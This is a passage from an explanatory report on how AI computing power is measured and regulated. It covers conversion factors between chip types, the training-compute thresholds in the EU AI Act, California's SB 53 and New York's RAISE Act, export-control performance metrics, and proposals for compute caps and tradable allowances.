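A seller could exploit this. To deliver 1,000 units at the D-PIN weights, it could supply about 1,330 H20s or 1,960 Ascends. The H20s would have the peak arithmetic of 200 H100s, and the Ascends that of about 745. The seller would deliver whichever set cost less. If that was the H20s, a buyer who needed arithmetic would get about a quarter of what the Ascends would have provided. Chicago's grain elevator owners profited in the same way from the range of quality within a single wheat grade.

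### The D-PIN measurements

KunlunMeta tried its unit in an office complex in Shanghai in August 2026, on ten servers with eight chips each. Four servers had the Ascend 910B, two had the C500 from the Chinese maker Muxi, two had the H20, one had the MI300X, and one had the MI308X, a slower version of the MI300X for China. To rate a server, the company adds up the factors of the server's chips and subtracts 5% for losses on the links between them. The ten servers total 59.5 units.

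Li and colleagues publish two factors for several chips. The calibrated factor comes from the company's own benchmarks and customers' jobs, while the datasheet factor comes from the formula above:

| Chip | Calibrated factor | Datasheet factor | Difference, relative to calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 1.14 | 1.26 | +10.5% |
| MI300X | 0.89 | 1.55 | +74.2% |
| Ascend 910B | 0.74 | 0.51 | −31.1% |
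| C500 | 0.68 | 0.47 | −30.9% |

The percentages are relative to the calibrated factor. Relative to the datasheet factor, calibration lowers the MI300X's factor by 43% and raises the Ascend's by 45%. An MI300X counts as three Ascends on the datasheet scale but only 1.2 on the calibrated one.

The paper concludes that specifications alone cannot show how much compute a machine delivers, so someone has to measure it. The inputs for the MI300X match AMD's published specifications, so the paper attributes the gap to calibration rather than a mistake in the data.

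No choice of weights could bring the MI300X down to 0.89, because a weighted average can't be lower than its smallest term and the MI300X roughly equals or beats the H100 on all five specifications. Either the MI300X achieves a smaller share of its potential than the H100 does, perhaps because of its software, or KunlunMeta's tests are wrong.

The Ascend's calibrated factor is harder to believe. The chip has less than half the H100's speed, memory bandwidth and link bandwidth. It could do 74% of an H100's work only if it used its hardware much more fully than the H100 does, or if the jobs depended mainly on memory size. Li and colleagues offer possible explanations, such as cautious specifications for Chinese chips, but make no claim about the cause.

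KunlunMeta's preprint shows that the two methods disagree, but not which is closer to the truth. The company has not published the calibration records that could settle this, and it states that nobody can reproduce the calibrated factors from datasheets. Yet it requires a metering system to disclose enough for outsiders to recompute its results. KunlunMeta also has not run its method for fitting the weights on a full set of measurements. None of its ten servers contains an H100, the chip that defines the unit, although the preprint also reports communication tests on a separate machine with eight H100s. The company has an interest in the result too, since it bills in these units and six of its ten servers hold Chinese chips whose value in those units rises with calibration.

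The total of 59.5 units also mixes the two scales. The company had no calibration records for the H20 and the MI308X, so it used datasheet factors for the three servers with those chips, which account for a third of the total. The MI308X server therefore counts for 8.50 units and the MI300X server for only 6.76, although the two chips differ only in speed and the MI308X is less than a fifth as fast. The paper acknowledges that this result comes from mixing methods, not from performance.

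If every conversion used datasheet factors, the ten servers would total about 54.4 units, only 9% less, because the errors for overrated and underrated chips largely cancel out. The total for a register of many different chips might therefore look accurate even when most of its conversion factors are wrong, but a buyer of only MI300Xs would bear the full error.

Li and colleagues also check their billing. The servers billed about 33,000 unit-hours in the first month, which matches 59.5 units × 720 hours × 78% utilisation. But any other set of conversion factors would also pass this check, because it would change both sides equally. The unit is also supposed to shrink when chips overheat or fail, but they set both corrections to zero here, so the trial provides little evidence about them.

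### Why the right factor depends on the job

Better measurements would still leave a problem, because a chip can be fast at one job and slow at another. It reads numbers from memory and does arithmetic with them, and whichever takes longer limits its speed. Under the roofline model, a standard tool in computer engineering, a chip's attainable speed is either its peak speed or its memory bandwidth times the number of operations the job does per byte read, whichever is smaller.

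The table applies the model to three kinds of job. Speeds are in trillions of operations a second, with H100-equivalents in brackets.

| Operations per byte | H100 | H20 | Ascend 910B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 67 | 80 (1.19) | 32 (0.48) |
| 100 | 335 | 148 (0.44) | 160 (0.48) |
| 500 | 989 | 148 (0.15) | 376 (0.38) |

The H20 outperforms the H100 on the first job but does less than a sixth of the H100's work on the last, so the conversion factor between them changes eightfold. In this model, the H20's D-PIN score of 0.75 is exact only for jobs with about 59 operations per byte. The Ascend's score of 0.51 is too high for every job, because the formula also counts memory size and energy efficiency, which don't affect speed here.

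All three kinds of job occur in practice. When a language model with 16-bit parameters writes text for one user, the chip does one multiplication and one addition for each two-byte parameter it reads, or about one operation per byte. Serving 20 users together raises this to about 20 operations per byte, because the chip uses each parameter it reads for all of them. This estimate leaves out the stored text of each conversation, which the chip also has to read. When the model reads a long prompt, the chip processes many tokens together and does far more arithmetic per byte.

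McDougall, Scott and Sankaralingam (2025), in *Agora*, ran eight language models on one server with eight B200s, varying the number of simultaneous requests and the length of text. They recorded how much arithmetic, memory bandwidth and link traffic each run used. Use of a single resource varied by up to 45 times. The mix of resources used depended on both the model and how the operator ran it, so knowing the model was not enough to predict it. Hours on one type of chip are therefore several different goods, even before anyone converts them into hours on another type.

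### Several units, or a published range

One reply is to define a unit for each main type of work, such as training, reading prompts and writing text. Tianyi Cloud's SCU does something similar by changing its weights with the task. Separate units would remove the largest errors, since nobody would have to average the H20's strength at writing text with its weakness at training. But the categories would have to be narrow. According to the roofline table, a company that writes text should prefer the H20 to the Ascend if it serves 20 users at a time, but the Ascend if it serves 100. Each new category also divides the traders into smaller groups, which a common unit was supposed to avoid.

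A publisher could instead give a range for each chip. In the roofline model, the Ascend is worth 0.38 to 0.48 H100s, which may be precise enough for many purposes, but the H20's range of 0.15 to 1.19 is almost useless as a price guide. Li and colleagues propose fitting the weights to measured performance and publishing the uncertainty with them. That uncertainty would show how precisely the data determine the average, but not how far a particular buyer's job lies from it.

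Ranges work better in a register than on an exchange. A thousand each of the H100, H20 and Ascend equal about 2,670 H100-equivalents for generating text for a few users, and about 1,530 for arithmetic-heavy work. A regulator concerned with large training runs can use the lower figure because it knows which kind of work it wants to limit. An exchange has customers who do many kinds of work, so it can't choose one kind for them all.

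Markets can tolerate imperfect conversion, though. Sellers of US Treasury bond futures may deliver any of several bonds at fixed conversion factors, and they choose the cheapest. Traders account for this in the price. A buyer who receives an unwanted bond can resell it for nearly its full value, but a developer who receives H20s for a training run has to find someone else to use them while the rental period runs down.

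McDougall and colleagues, one of whom works at NVIDIA, would bill customers for the resources they use instead of converting chips. Their system keeps a quarter of the hourly price as a fixed charge and divides the rest equally among arithmetic, memory bandwidth and link traffic. Suppose that the flat price is $3.00 and that a customer uses twice the average bandwidth, half the average arithmetic and no links:

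- $0.75 fixed + $1.50 for bandwidth + $0.38 for arithmetic = $2.63

If bandwidth earned half of the usage revenue and each of the others a quarter, the same customer would pay $3.28 and face a surcharge instead of a discount. The weights have moved from the unit into the price, and the paper acknowledges that "there is no weight-free price over a vector". It uses equal shares because customers can check them without seeing the provider's costs.

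## The case for counting operations in law

McDougall and colleagues had to choose weights because they wanted to price everything a customer gets from a chip. Lawmakers can avoid weights by counting the arithmetic operations in a training run. A run of 10^25 FLOP is the same size whether NVIDIA, AMD or Huawei made the chips, so nobody has to decide how many Ascends equal an H100. The European Union, California and New York all use such a count to pick out the models they regulate most closely. American export officials, who regulate chips instead of models, use a related measure based on operations per second.

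### Why regulators like the count

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the developers of general-purpose models, with further duties for models that pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission rejects a precise list of capabilities as unfeasible because these models have so many uses. It prefers training compute, which combines model size and the amount of training data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily, though it calls this an imperfect proxy for what a model can do.

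Developers can also calculate the planned number of operations before training starts, because large runs need chips booked well in advance, whereas test scores require a model to test. The Commission expects an estimate before the main training run. If the estimate exceeds the threshold for systemic risk, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks.

California's legislators wrote similar reasoning into SB 53. Every year a state department must consider whether to update the law's definitions. Under the text archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the department must consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. An operation count does well on the first two points but less well on the third, since the figures usually come from the developer's own records.

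The thresholds are also meant to spare small developers. At 40% utilisation and $2.50 an hour for an H100, the rent for a run at each threshold would be:

| Training compute | H100 hours | Rent |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP (EU, general-purpose) | 70,000 | $175,000 |
| 10^25 FLOP (EU, systemic risk) | 7 million | $17.5 million |
| 10^26 operations (California, New York) | 70 million | $175 million |

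Official estimates are similar. In its questions and answers on the Act, the European Commission puts the cost of a model trained with 10^25 operations in the tens of millions. According to a statement quoted in a California Legislature bill analysis, the companies training models with 10^26 operations spend hundreds of millions of dollars.

The argument about small developers therefore holds for the two higher thresholds but not for the lowest. A start-up can afford $175,000, and in the EU it would then have to provide the authorities with technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. The Act exempts developers of free, open-source models from some of these requirements.

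### The definitions in late 2026

Under the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have the capabilities that make it a systemic risk. The developer can contest this by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced models, but can't use its safety measures as grounds. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk.

The 10^23 FLOP threshold comes from the European Commission's non-binding guidelines. The Commission treats a model above it as general-purpose if the model can also produce text, speech, or images or video from text. The threshold is only an indication, and a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that only transcribes speech falls outside the definition. The consultation draft had proposed 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission explains that the draft's examples included several academic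 and non-profit research models, which it later judged unrepresentative of what the Act should cover.

A company that modifies someone else's model becomes its provider, with a provider's duties, if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For an original of 4 × 10^25 FLOP, the limit is about 1.3 × 10^25. If the company can neither learn nor estimate the original figure, the limit is a third of the relevant threshold, which for a systemic-risk model is 3.3 × 10^24. A developer that keeps its training compute secret can therefore leave its customers with a quarter of the limit they would otherwise have. The rule also applies to each modification separately. Three companies could modify a model in turn, each using 30% of the original compute, and it is unclear whether any would become a provider.

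SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. Unlike in Europe, the developer can't rebut the classification. A developer comes under the law as soon as it starts training a foundation model intending to use that much compute. The heavier duties, such as publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks, apply only if the developer and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Developers who meet only the compute test must provide a high-level transparency report, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

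New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its definition in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) matches California's, including the revenue test. Under the bill the legislature first passed, a model also had to cost more than $100 million in compute, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Governor Hochul objected that the bill lacked specificity and signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. Dropping the cost test made the law easier to apply, because chip prices no longer affect which models it covers.

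### What goes into the total

Besides the main training run, developers fine-tune the finished model on smaller sets of examples, generate synthetic training data with other models, and abandon experiments that fail. The Commission's guidelines deal with most of these activities, while the two American laws name only a few.

| Compute spent on | EU, for the 10^25 threshold | California and New York |
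|---|---|---|
| Original training run | Included | Included |
| Fine-tuning and other later training | Included | Included |
| Generating private synthetic data | Included, even for discarded samples | Not mentioned |
| Generating public synthetic data | Excluded | Not mentioned |
| Failed experiments | Excluded if they only taught the staff something | Not mentioned |
| Training models that are later merged | Included for every model | Not mentioned |
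| Training a larger model for the new one to imitate | Excluded | Not mentioned |
| Testing the finished model | Excluded | Not mentioned |

The rule on merging closes a loophole. A developer could train ten models with 2 × 10^24 FLOP each and average their parameters, producing a model that took 2 × 10^25 FLOP in total. The American laws count "material modifications" to an earlier model, but a court would have to decide whether merging several models qualifies.

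The exclusion for public data is easier to exploit. Suppose a model with 400 billion parameters writes 5 trillion tokens of training text. At two operations per parameter for each token, this takes 4 × 10^24 FLOP, or 40% of the EU threshold. The compute counts towards the next model if the developer keeps the text private, but not if it publishes the text, although the model learns the same from it either way. The Commission excludes this compute because developers often can't tell synthetic text on the public internet from any other text.

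Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, creates a bigger gap. A developer could use 5 × 10^25 FLOP on the larger model and 5 × 10^24 on its imitator, and the imitator would stay below the threshold unless the larger model's private output added enough compute to push it over. The original RAISE Act had a separate test for such models if their compute cost more than $5 million, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The amended definitions have no such test.

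The Commission counts only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates" for models without systemic risk and for the 10^23 threshold. Compute used to generate synthetic data, which can count towards the 10^25 threshold, may therefore not count towards the 10^23 threshold.

### Two ways to estimate the total

The guidelines let a developer calculate training compute from either the model or the chips. The first method is

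C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Predicting a token takes about two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much again, so the total is 2 + 4 = 6 operations. Repeated text counts every time. One of the Commission's examples was trained on 61 billion tokens, 164 times over, so its D is about 10 trillion.

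The second method is

C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip, and U the utilisation.

Meta published enough detail about Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, to try both methods. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens using 30.84 million H100 GPU hours. Meta reported utilisation of 38% to 43%, so 40% is a fair round figure.

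- From the model: 6 × 405 × 10^9 × 15.6 × 10^12 ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP
- From the chips: 30.84 × 10^6 × 3,600 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.40 ≈ 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP

The second estimate is 16% higher. Lost time probably explains part of the difference, because Meta measured utilisation while training was running, but the chip-hours may also include restarts and later fine-tuning. If 10% of the hours produced nothing, the second estimate would fall to about 4.0 × 10^25. The first estimate is also slightly too low, because 6 × P × D leaves out the work of comparing each token with earlier ones. For a model of this shape reading 8,192 tokens at a time, that work adds at most about 4%. Both estimates are well above the EU threshold and well below the American one.

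The omitted work grows with the length of the text. At 131,072 tokens, it could add as much as two thirds to the formula's count. The Commission says developers may ignore this work if the model has far more parameters than a twelfth of the number of tokens it reads at once, a condition that practically every language model meets. The arithmetic behind the formula supports a much stricter condition, that the model's width (the length of the list of numbers representing each token) be far larger than that twelfth. Llama has a width of 16,384 and 405 billion parameters.

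Developers may use any method that they believe is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. The two Llama estimates fall well within this margin, but the margin matters near the threshold, where a developer could in good faith report 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP for a run that used 1.25 × 10^25. The European Commission also asks for two significant figures, so a reported 2.3 × 10^25 looks precise, but the true figure could be anywhere from 1.6 to 3.0 × 10^25.

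The Commission's own examples suggest that the gap between the methods can be far wider. Its "Model H" has 1 billion parameters and took 370,000 H100 hours, which the Commission converts to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP by assuming 50% utilisation. To get the same result from 6 × P × D, the model would have needed about 108 trillion training tokens, three times as many as any other language model on the list. Three of the six others used fewer than about 17 trillion tokens. If Model H did too, the formula would put it under 10^23 FLOP, less than a sixth of the chip-hour estimate. Either the real utilisation was much lower than 50% or the chips spent much of their time on something else, such as running a larger model for this one to imitate. A developer that knows its chip-hours but has not measured utilisation cannot expect its estimate to stay within 30%.

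### The measure for exported chips

Export officials can't count the operations of a training run that has not happened yet, so they rate the chip. Their measure is Total Processing Performance (TPP), which is the peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. Officials use the highest result across all the precisions that the chip supports and ignore gains from sparsity. For the H100 SXM:

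- 16-bit: 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800
- 8-bit: 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800
- ordinary 32-bit: 67 × 32 ≈ 2,100

The first two results show why the formula includes bit length. Halving the precision doubles the speed, so a plain count of operations would give the same chip two different ratings. A maker could choose the lower one, and every new low-precision format would raise ratings even if the chip had hardly changed. Multiplying by bit length gives an 8-bit operation half the weight of a 16-bit one, so the chip gets the same rating at either precision. Older American formulas also had problems with precision and chip design, and officials replaced one of them in 2006.

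The current structure dates from October 2023, when the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set out two simplified classes of controlled chip. A chip belongs to the stricter class if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by chip area in square millimetres. The density threshold stops makers from avoiding the TPP limit by selling many small, fast chips in place of one large one. The H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres and a performance density of about 19.

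The second class covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. NVIDIA's H20 has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, so it narrowly falls outside both groups. TPP measures only arithmetic speed, not the fast memory that lets the H20 outperform the H100 at generating text for a few users.

A newer rule sets thresholds for memory bandwidth as well as TPP. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the review of some chip exports to China and Macau. Officials previously presumed they would refuse a licence for these chips. They now decide case by case if a chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its total DRAM bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review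 for H200 Chips to China and Macau* explains that total DRAM bandwidth is the combined speed at which the chip exchanges data with its main memory.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth, GB/s | Below both limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 SXM | 15,800 | 3,350 | Yes |
| NVIDIA H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| NVIDIA B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The MI325X falls under the TPP limit by less than 1%. The Bureau names it and the H200 as examples of chips that qualify, so it probably chose the limits with particular products in mind. Officials have also used TPP for tariffs. EMSNow's *A Mixed Bag of Chips* describes a 25% American tariff on chips that have a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and also meet a memory bandwidth test.

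An independent American laboratory has to test a sample from each batch and confirm the exporter's figures for TPP, memory bandwidth and several other specifications. A laboratory can do this because a chip's peak speed stays the same whoever runs it, whereas a training run is over by the time an inspector arrives.

TPP can also be added across chips. The export regulations, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, require licence applicants to state the total TPP of all the chips in an application, which for 10,000 H200s is about 158 million. The same passage mentions countries with a maximum TPP allocation. Those allocations were part of the Commerce Department's January 2025 rule on the worldwide spread of AI chips, but the department has announced that it is rescinding that rule, as Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026) notes.

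### Sparse models

Many recent language models have separate groups of parameters, called experts, and use only a few of these groups for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with published training details, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. Its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens.

- All parameters: 6 × 671 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP
- Parameters in use: 6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

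The EU threshold lies between the two figures. The guidelines define P as the total number of parameters, but they give the formula only for "some dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. Their more general method multiplies the number of training passes by the operations in each pass, which supports the lower figure.

Chip-hours rule out the higher figure. DeepSeek reported 2.79 million hours on H800s, an export version of the H100 with the same arithmetic speed. Even at 100% utilisation and 8-bit precision, those chips could have done only 2.0 × 10^25 operations in that time. The American laws have no formula, but they refer to the operations used in training, which also supports the lower figure.

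### Low-precision arithmetic

The Commission counts operations equally at every precision, so a threshold becomes cheaper to reach as developers move to lower precision. TPP avoids this by giving 8-bit operations half the weight of 16-bit ones. A legal threshold could do the same, but lawmakers would first have to decide that an 8-bit operation contributes half as much to a model, which a chip's speed doesn't show.

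Compute is harder to estimate from chip-hours when a run mixes precisions. Suppose a run takes 5 million H100 hours, half of them at 8 bits and half at 16, and the developer assumes 35% utilisation throughout. The total is 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP using the 16-bit peak speed, 9.3 × 10^24 using the average of the two peaks, and 1.2 × 10^25 using the 8-bit peak. Only the last total exceeds the EU threshold. The guidelines explain how to average the speeds of different chips, but give no rule for one chip that switches precision. The three totals would agree if the developer measured utilisation against whichever peak it used in the formula.

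A smaller problem is that the EU threshold mentions only floating-point operations, whereas California and New York also count integer operations. Developers rarely train large models with integers, but the H100 can do integer arithmetic, and a literal reader of the EU Act could leave integer operations out of the count.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, a program or another model scores them, and training favours the attempts that score well. Most of the compute may go into generating the attempts. The American laws count computing for reinforcement learning but do not define what that covers. Besides generating the attempts, it could include running the model that scores them, or even testing code on ordinary processors, since the laws count integer operations.

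The Commission excludes the compute used to train a scoring model, but its guidelines have no rule specifically for practice attempts. These attempts probably count toward the 10^25 threshold, because the Commission's general rule covers all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, and its rule on private synthetic data covers discarded samples. For the narrower total, it is much less clear whether an attempt contributes "directly" to an update, especially if the developer discards it.

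A hypothetical model has 100 billion parameters and has received 8 × 10^24 FLOP of ordinary training. In reinforcement learning, it generates 12 trillion tokens of attempts, and the developer trains it on 1 trillion of them.

- Writing the attempts: 2 × 10^11 × 12 × 10^12 = 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP
- Learning from them: 6 × 10^11 × 10^12 = 0.6 × 10^24 FLOP

If the attempts count, the total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and the model is presumed to pose a systemic risk. Without them, the total is 8.6 × 10^24. The same uncertainty affects a company that buys the model after its ordinary training and does the reinforcement learning itself. The company becomes the provider if it uses more than a third of the original compute, or about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP. It has used 3.0 × 10^24 if the attempts count and 0.6 × 10^24 if they don't.

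## The case for capping compute and trading allowances

The thresholds in today's laws trigger duties, but a developer that meets those duties may still train as large a model as it can afford. Several groups want a cap instead, because they fear that a sufficiently capable AI could wipe out humanity. To save energy and help smaller firms, two researchers have proposed limiting the compute used to run models and letting companies trade their allowances, as American power stations traded the right to emit sulphur dioxide.

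### Chips, chip-hours and single runs

A cap can apply to the chips a company owns, the chip-hours it uses in a period, or the FLOP in one training run. A company with 10,000 H100s, running them all year at 40% utilisation, uses 87.6 million chip-hours and performs about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Each kind of cap would restrict it differently:

- A cap of 10,000 chips limits how fast the company can compute, but it could spend the whole year, or three years, on a single model.
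- A cap of 7 million chip-hours a year holds the total to about 10^25 FLOP, however many chips the company owns, until faster chips do more in each hour.
- A cap of 10^24 FLOP per run limits the size of each model, but the company could train 120 of them a year.

### The proposed ceilings

Most of the safety proposals cap individual training runs. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) drafted a treaty that would ban models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP and regulate those above 10^21. The ban covers possession and use as well as development, so it would outlaw existing models such as Llama 3.1 405B. The treaty defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation, so a literal reader could argue that almost none of the operations in a typical 16-bit training run count as FLOP.

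A companion paper, *Taking control* (2023), also by Miotti, proposes a new international laboratory called MAGIC, which would set and update the ceiling and would alone be allowed to train models above it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists Akash Wasil as co-author of both papers.

The most detailed draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until someone can show how to build it safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring from 10^22. Existing models could stay in service, but nobody could train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP. The draft counts either the actual operations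 or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so switching to 8-bit operations doesn't give a developer a larger allowance. The definitions leave unclear whether successive runs on the same existing model count as one.

The MIRI draft also restricts hardware. Any cluster with more speed or more memory than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at 8 bits and 50% utilisation would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so a secret run on a cluster below the limit would be very slow. The memory limit can be much stricter than the speed limit, since 14 H20s exceed it with the arithmetic speed of only about two H100s. The council in charge, which at first would include only the United States and China, could also limit how many AI chips the world produces each year.

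Like the European Commission, Scher and colleagues use compute as a stand-in for what a model can do. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* argues that the threshold should be low because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs.

Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) would allow runs a thousand times larger. It also counts more computing toward a model's total, including what was used to produce the training data and to train any earlier model that produced that data, back to the point where a person made a significant change. This would close the gap that distillation leaves in the European count. *A Narrow Path*, from the campaign group ControlAI, has the same aim as the MIRI draft and proposes that national laws, followed by international institutions, prevent anyone from building superintelligence for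 20 years. Its executive summary gives no figure for compute.

| Proposal | Ceiling | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti, treaty | 10^24 FLOP per model | Member states at first, later an agency |
| Miotti, *Taking control* | 10^24 FLOP per model, except at MAGIC | MAGIC |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP per run, 10^23 for further training of old models | A technical body, subject to an American or Chinese veto |
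| Keep the Future Human | 10^27 FLOP per model, and 10^20 FLOP/s when running | An international agency |

None of these ceilings is tradable, because they apply equally to everyone except MAGIC and so leave nothing to share out. Trading becomes possible only once a regulator fixes a total and divides it.

### How the sulphur dioxide market worked

Congress created the sulphur dioxide market in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 to reduce acid rain. Each allowance let a power station emit one ton in a given year or any later one. The allowances eventually permitted a total of 8.95 million tons a year, about half of what power stations had emitted in 1980.

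The Environmental Protection Agency gave away nearly all the allowances, in proportion to the fuel each plant had burned in the late 1980s. The first phase began in 1995 with 110 of the dirtiest plants, which received allowances at a rate of 2.5 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million British thermal units of heat. A plant whose fuel had supplied 40 trillion units a year therefore received 50,000 allowances. Instruments in the chimney measured the flow of gas and the concentration of sulphur dioxide, and the plant reported hourly figures to the agency.

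Owners could bank unused allowances but not borrow from future years. Many cut their emissions early and saved allowances for the stricter second phase, which began in 2000. For each excess ton, a plant paid $2,000, adjusted for inflation, and lost one of its allowances for the next year. Allowances cost less than $200 for most of the 1990s, so buying them was far cheaper than paying the penalty.

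Compute has nothing like the chimney instrument yet. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes one possible substitute, a FLOP quota that an outside authority validates and the chip enforces. Existing chips could get this feature through a firmware update. *Keep the Future Human* suggests licences for a set amount of training or inference, after which the user needs new permission. Such quotas would be tradable allowances if holders could sell what they didn't use.

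### Two firms under one total

Suppose that firms A and B each use 100 units of compute a year, where a unit is 10^24 FLOP, and that a regulator wants to cut the total from 200 to 140. It gives each firm 70 allowances. A has inefficient software, so cutting its use by q units costs it only $10,000 × q². B has already made the easy savings, so the same cut costs it $30,000 × q².

Without trade, each firm cuts 30 units. With trade, A cuts more and sells the allowances it frees to B, until cutting one more unit would cost both firms the same. At that point A cuts 45 units, B cuts 15, and the price of an allowance is $900,000.

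| | Firm A | Firm B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost without trade | $9.00m | $27.00m | $36.00m |
| Cost of cuts with trade | $20.25m | $6.75m | $27.00m |
| Payment for 15 allowances | −$13.50m | +$13.50m | 0 |
| Net cost with trade | $6.75m | $20.25m | $27.00m |

Total use is 140 units with or without trade, but trade lowers the cost by a quarter and both firms gain. The regulator doesn't need to know which firm can save compute more cheaply.

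### A scheme for running models

Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, apply this approach to inference. They leave out training because they think a cap on it would be harsh, unrealistic and bad for research. Each company would receive free allowances according to a formula from existing carbon markets:

A = O × B × C

O is the number of operations the company uses for inference, B is a benchmark for the power needed per operation, and C is an adjustment that the governing body sets for each company. A company that needs less power than the benchmark can sell or bank its spare allowances. One that needs more has to buy more allowances or pay a heavy penalty.

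Despite its name, the scheme has no fixed cap. It rewards companies for using less power per operation, but O is whatever the company uses, perhaps averaged over two years, so a company that computes more receives more allowances. If the benchmark fell by 10% while computing grew by 30%, the number of allowances would rise by 17%.

Bornstein and Bedi offer a proof that companies would compute less under their scheme. In their model, a company weighs the better performance it gets from x operations against a cost of a per operation, and chooses

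x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1))

where k describes how quickly errors fall as compute grows. An allowance price of b per operation raises the cost from a to a + b. With k = 1 and b three times a, the company halves its computing. But the model takes b as given, and the number of allowances has no effect on x. A tax of b would have the same result. If the governing body issued more allowances than companies needed, b would fall to zero and so would the reduction. The proof also ignores the extra allowances that a company earns by computing more, which weaken its reason to cut back.

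### When the danger comes from one large run

Bornstein and Bedi are worried about electricity and emissions, which add up across companies, so a kilowatt-hour saved by one offsets a kilowatt-hour used by another. The danger that concerns MIRI and Miotti depends mainly on the most capable model anyone trains, and a hundred runs of 10^24 FLOP don't produce the same model as one run of 10^26 FLOP.

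In the two-firm example, trade leaves the total unchanged but raises B's share from 70 units to 85. If B puts everything into one model, its largest possible run grows from 7.0 × 10^25 FLOP to 8.5 × 10^25. The same is likely to happen in a real market, because the developer who expects to gain the most from a larger model will usually pay the most for allowances. Banking makes this problem worse, since a company could save its allowances for several years and use them all on one run.

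The sulphur market had a milder version of this problem. The damage from acid rain depends on where the sulphur lands as well as on the total, and critics feared that purchased allowances would create "hot spots" around some plants. Congress therefore kept the local air-quality limits in force, and plants had to meet them however many allowances they held. Later rules restricted trade between states to protect places downwind, and the price of the original allowances fell to almost nothing.

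A compute regulator could likewise combine a tradable total with a ceiling on each run that developers could not exceed by buying more allowances. With a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP, B could use its 85 units for eight runs of the maximum size and a smaller one. Neither trading nor banking would then change the size of the largest run. If B had wanted extra allowances for one huge model, it might pay less for them, so the savings from trade would shrink.

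This answers the objection as long as inspectors can tell one large run from several small ones. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* warns that a developer could split a run into pieces that each stay under a chip-level cap. But a regulator who can enforce the ceiling has already dealt with the largest run, so the tradable total needs another justification. One is saving electricity. Another would apply if someone had already trained a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues accept that governments would then have to control inference as well as training, and a limit on total inference would restrict how many copies of the model could work at once.

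### Moving abroad

A power station has to stay near the customers on its grid, but an AI company can rent chips in another country and serve the same users from there. Bornstein and Bedi call this "AI leakage" and would give companies free allowances to discourage it. Free allowances only help if a company loses them when it leaves, because otherwise it could sell them and move anyway.

Relocation is a more serious problem for a limit on dangerous models, because a model would be as dangerous abroad as at home. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Their draft agreement therefore bars members from selling AI chips to non-members, which also gives non-members a reason to join. *Taking control* would let one major country begin with a national cap and then draft the treaty. But in *Datacenter Bans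 or AI Deregulation?*, ControlAI opposes an American ban on new data centres as unilateral disarmament and prefers agreements that bind each country only if the others join. A ban on data centres would put a country at a greater disadvantage than a ceiling on its largest training runs, but a country that went first would face a similar difficulty with either.

### Free allowances and established companies

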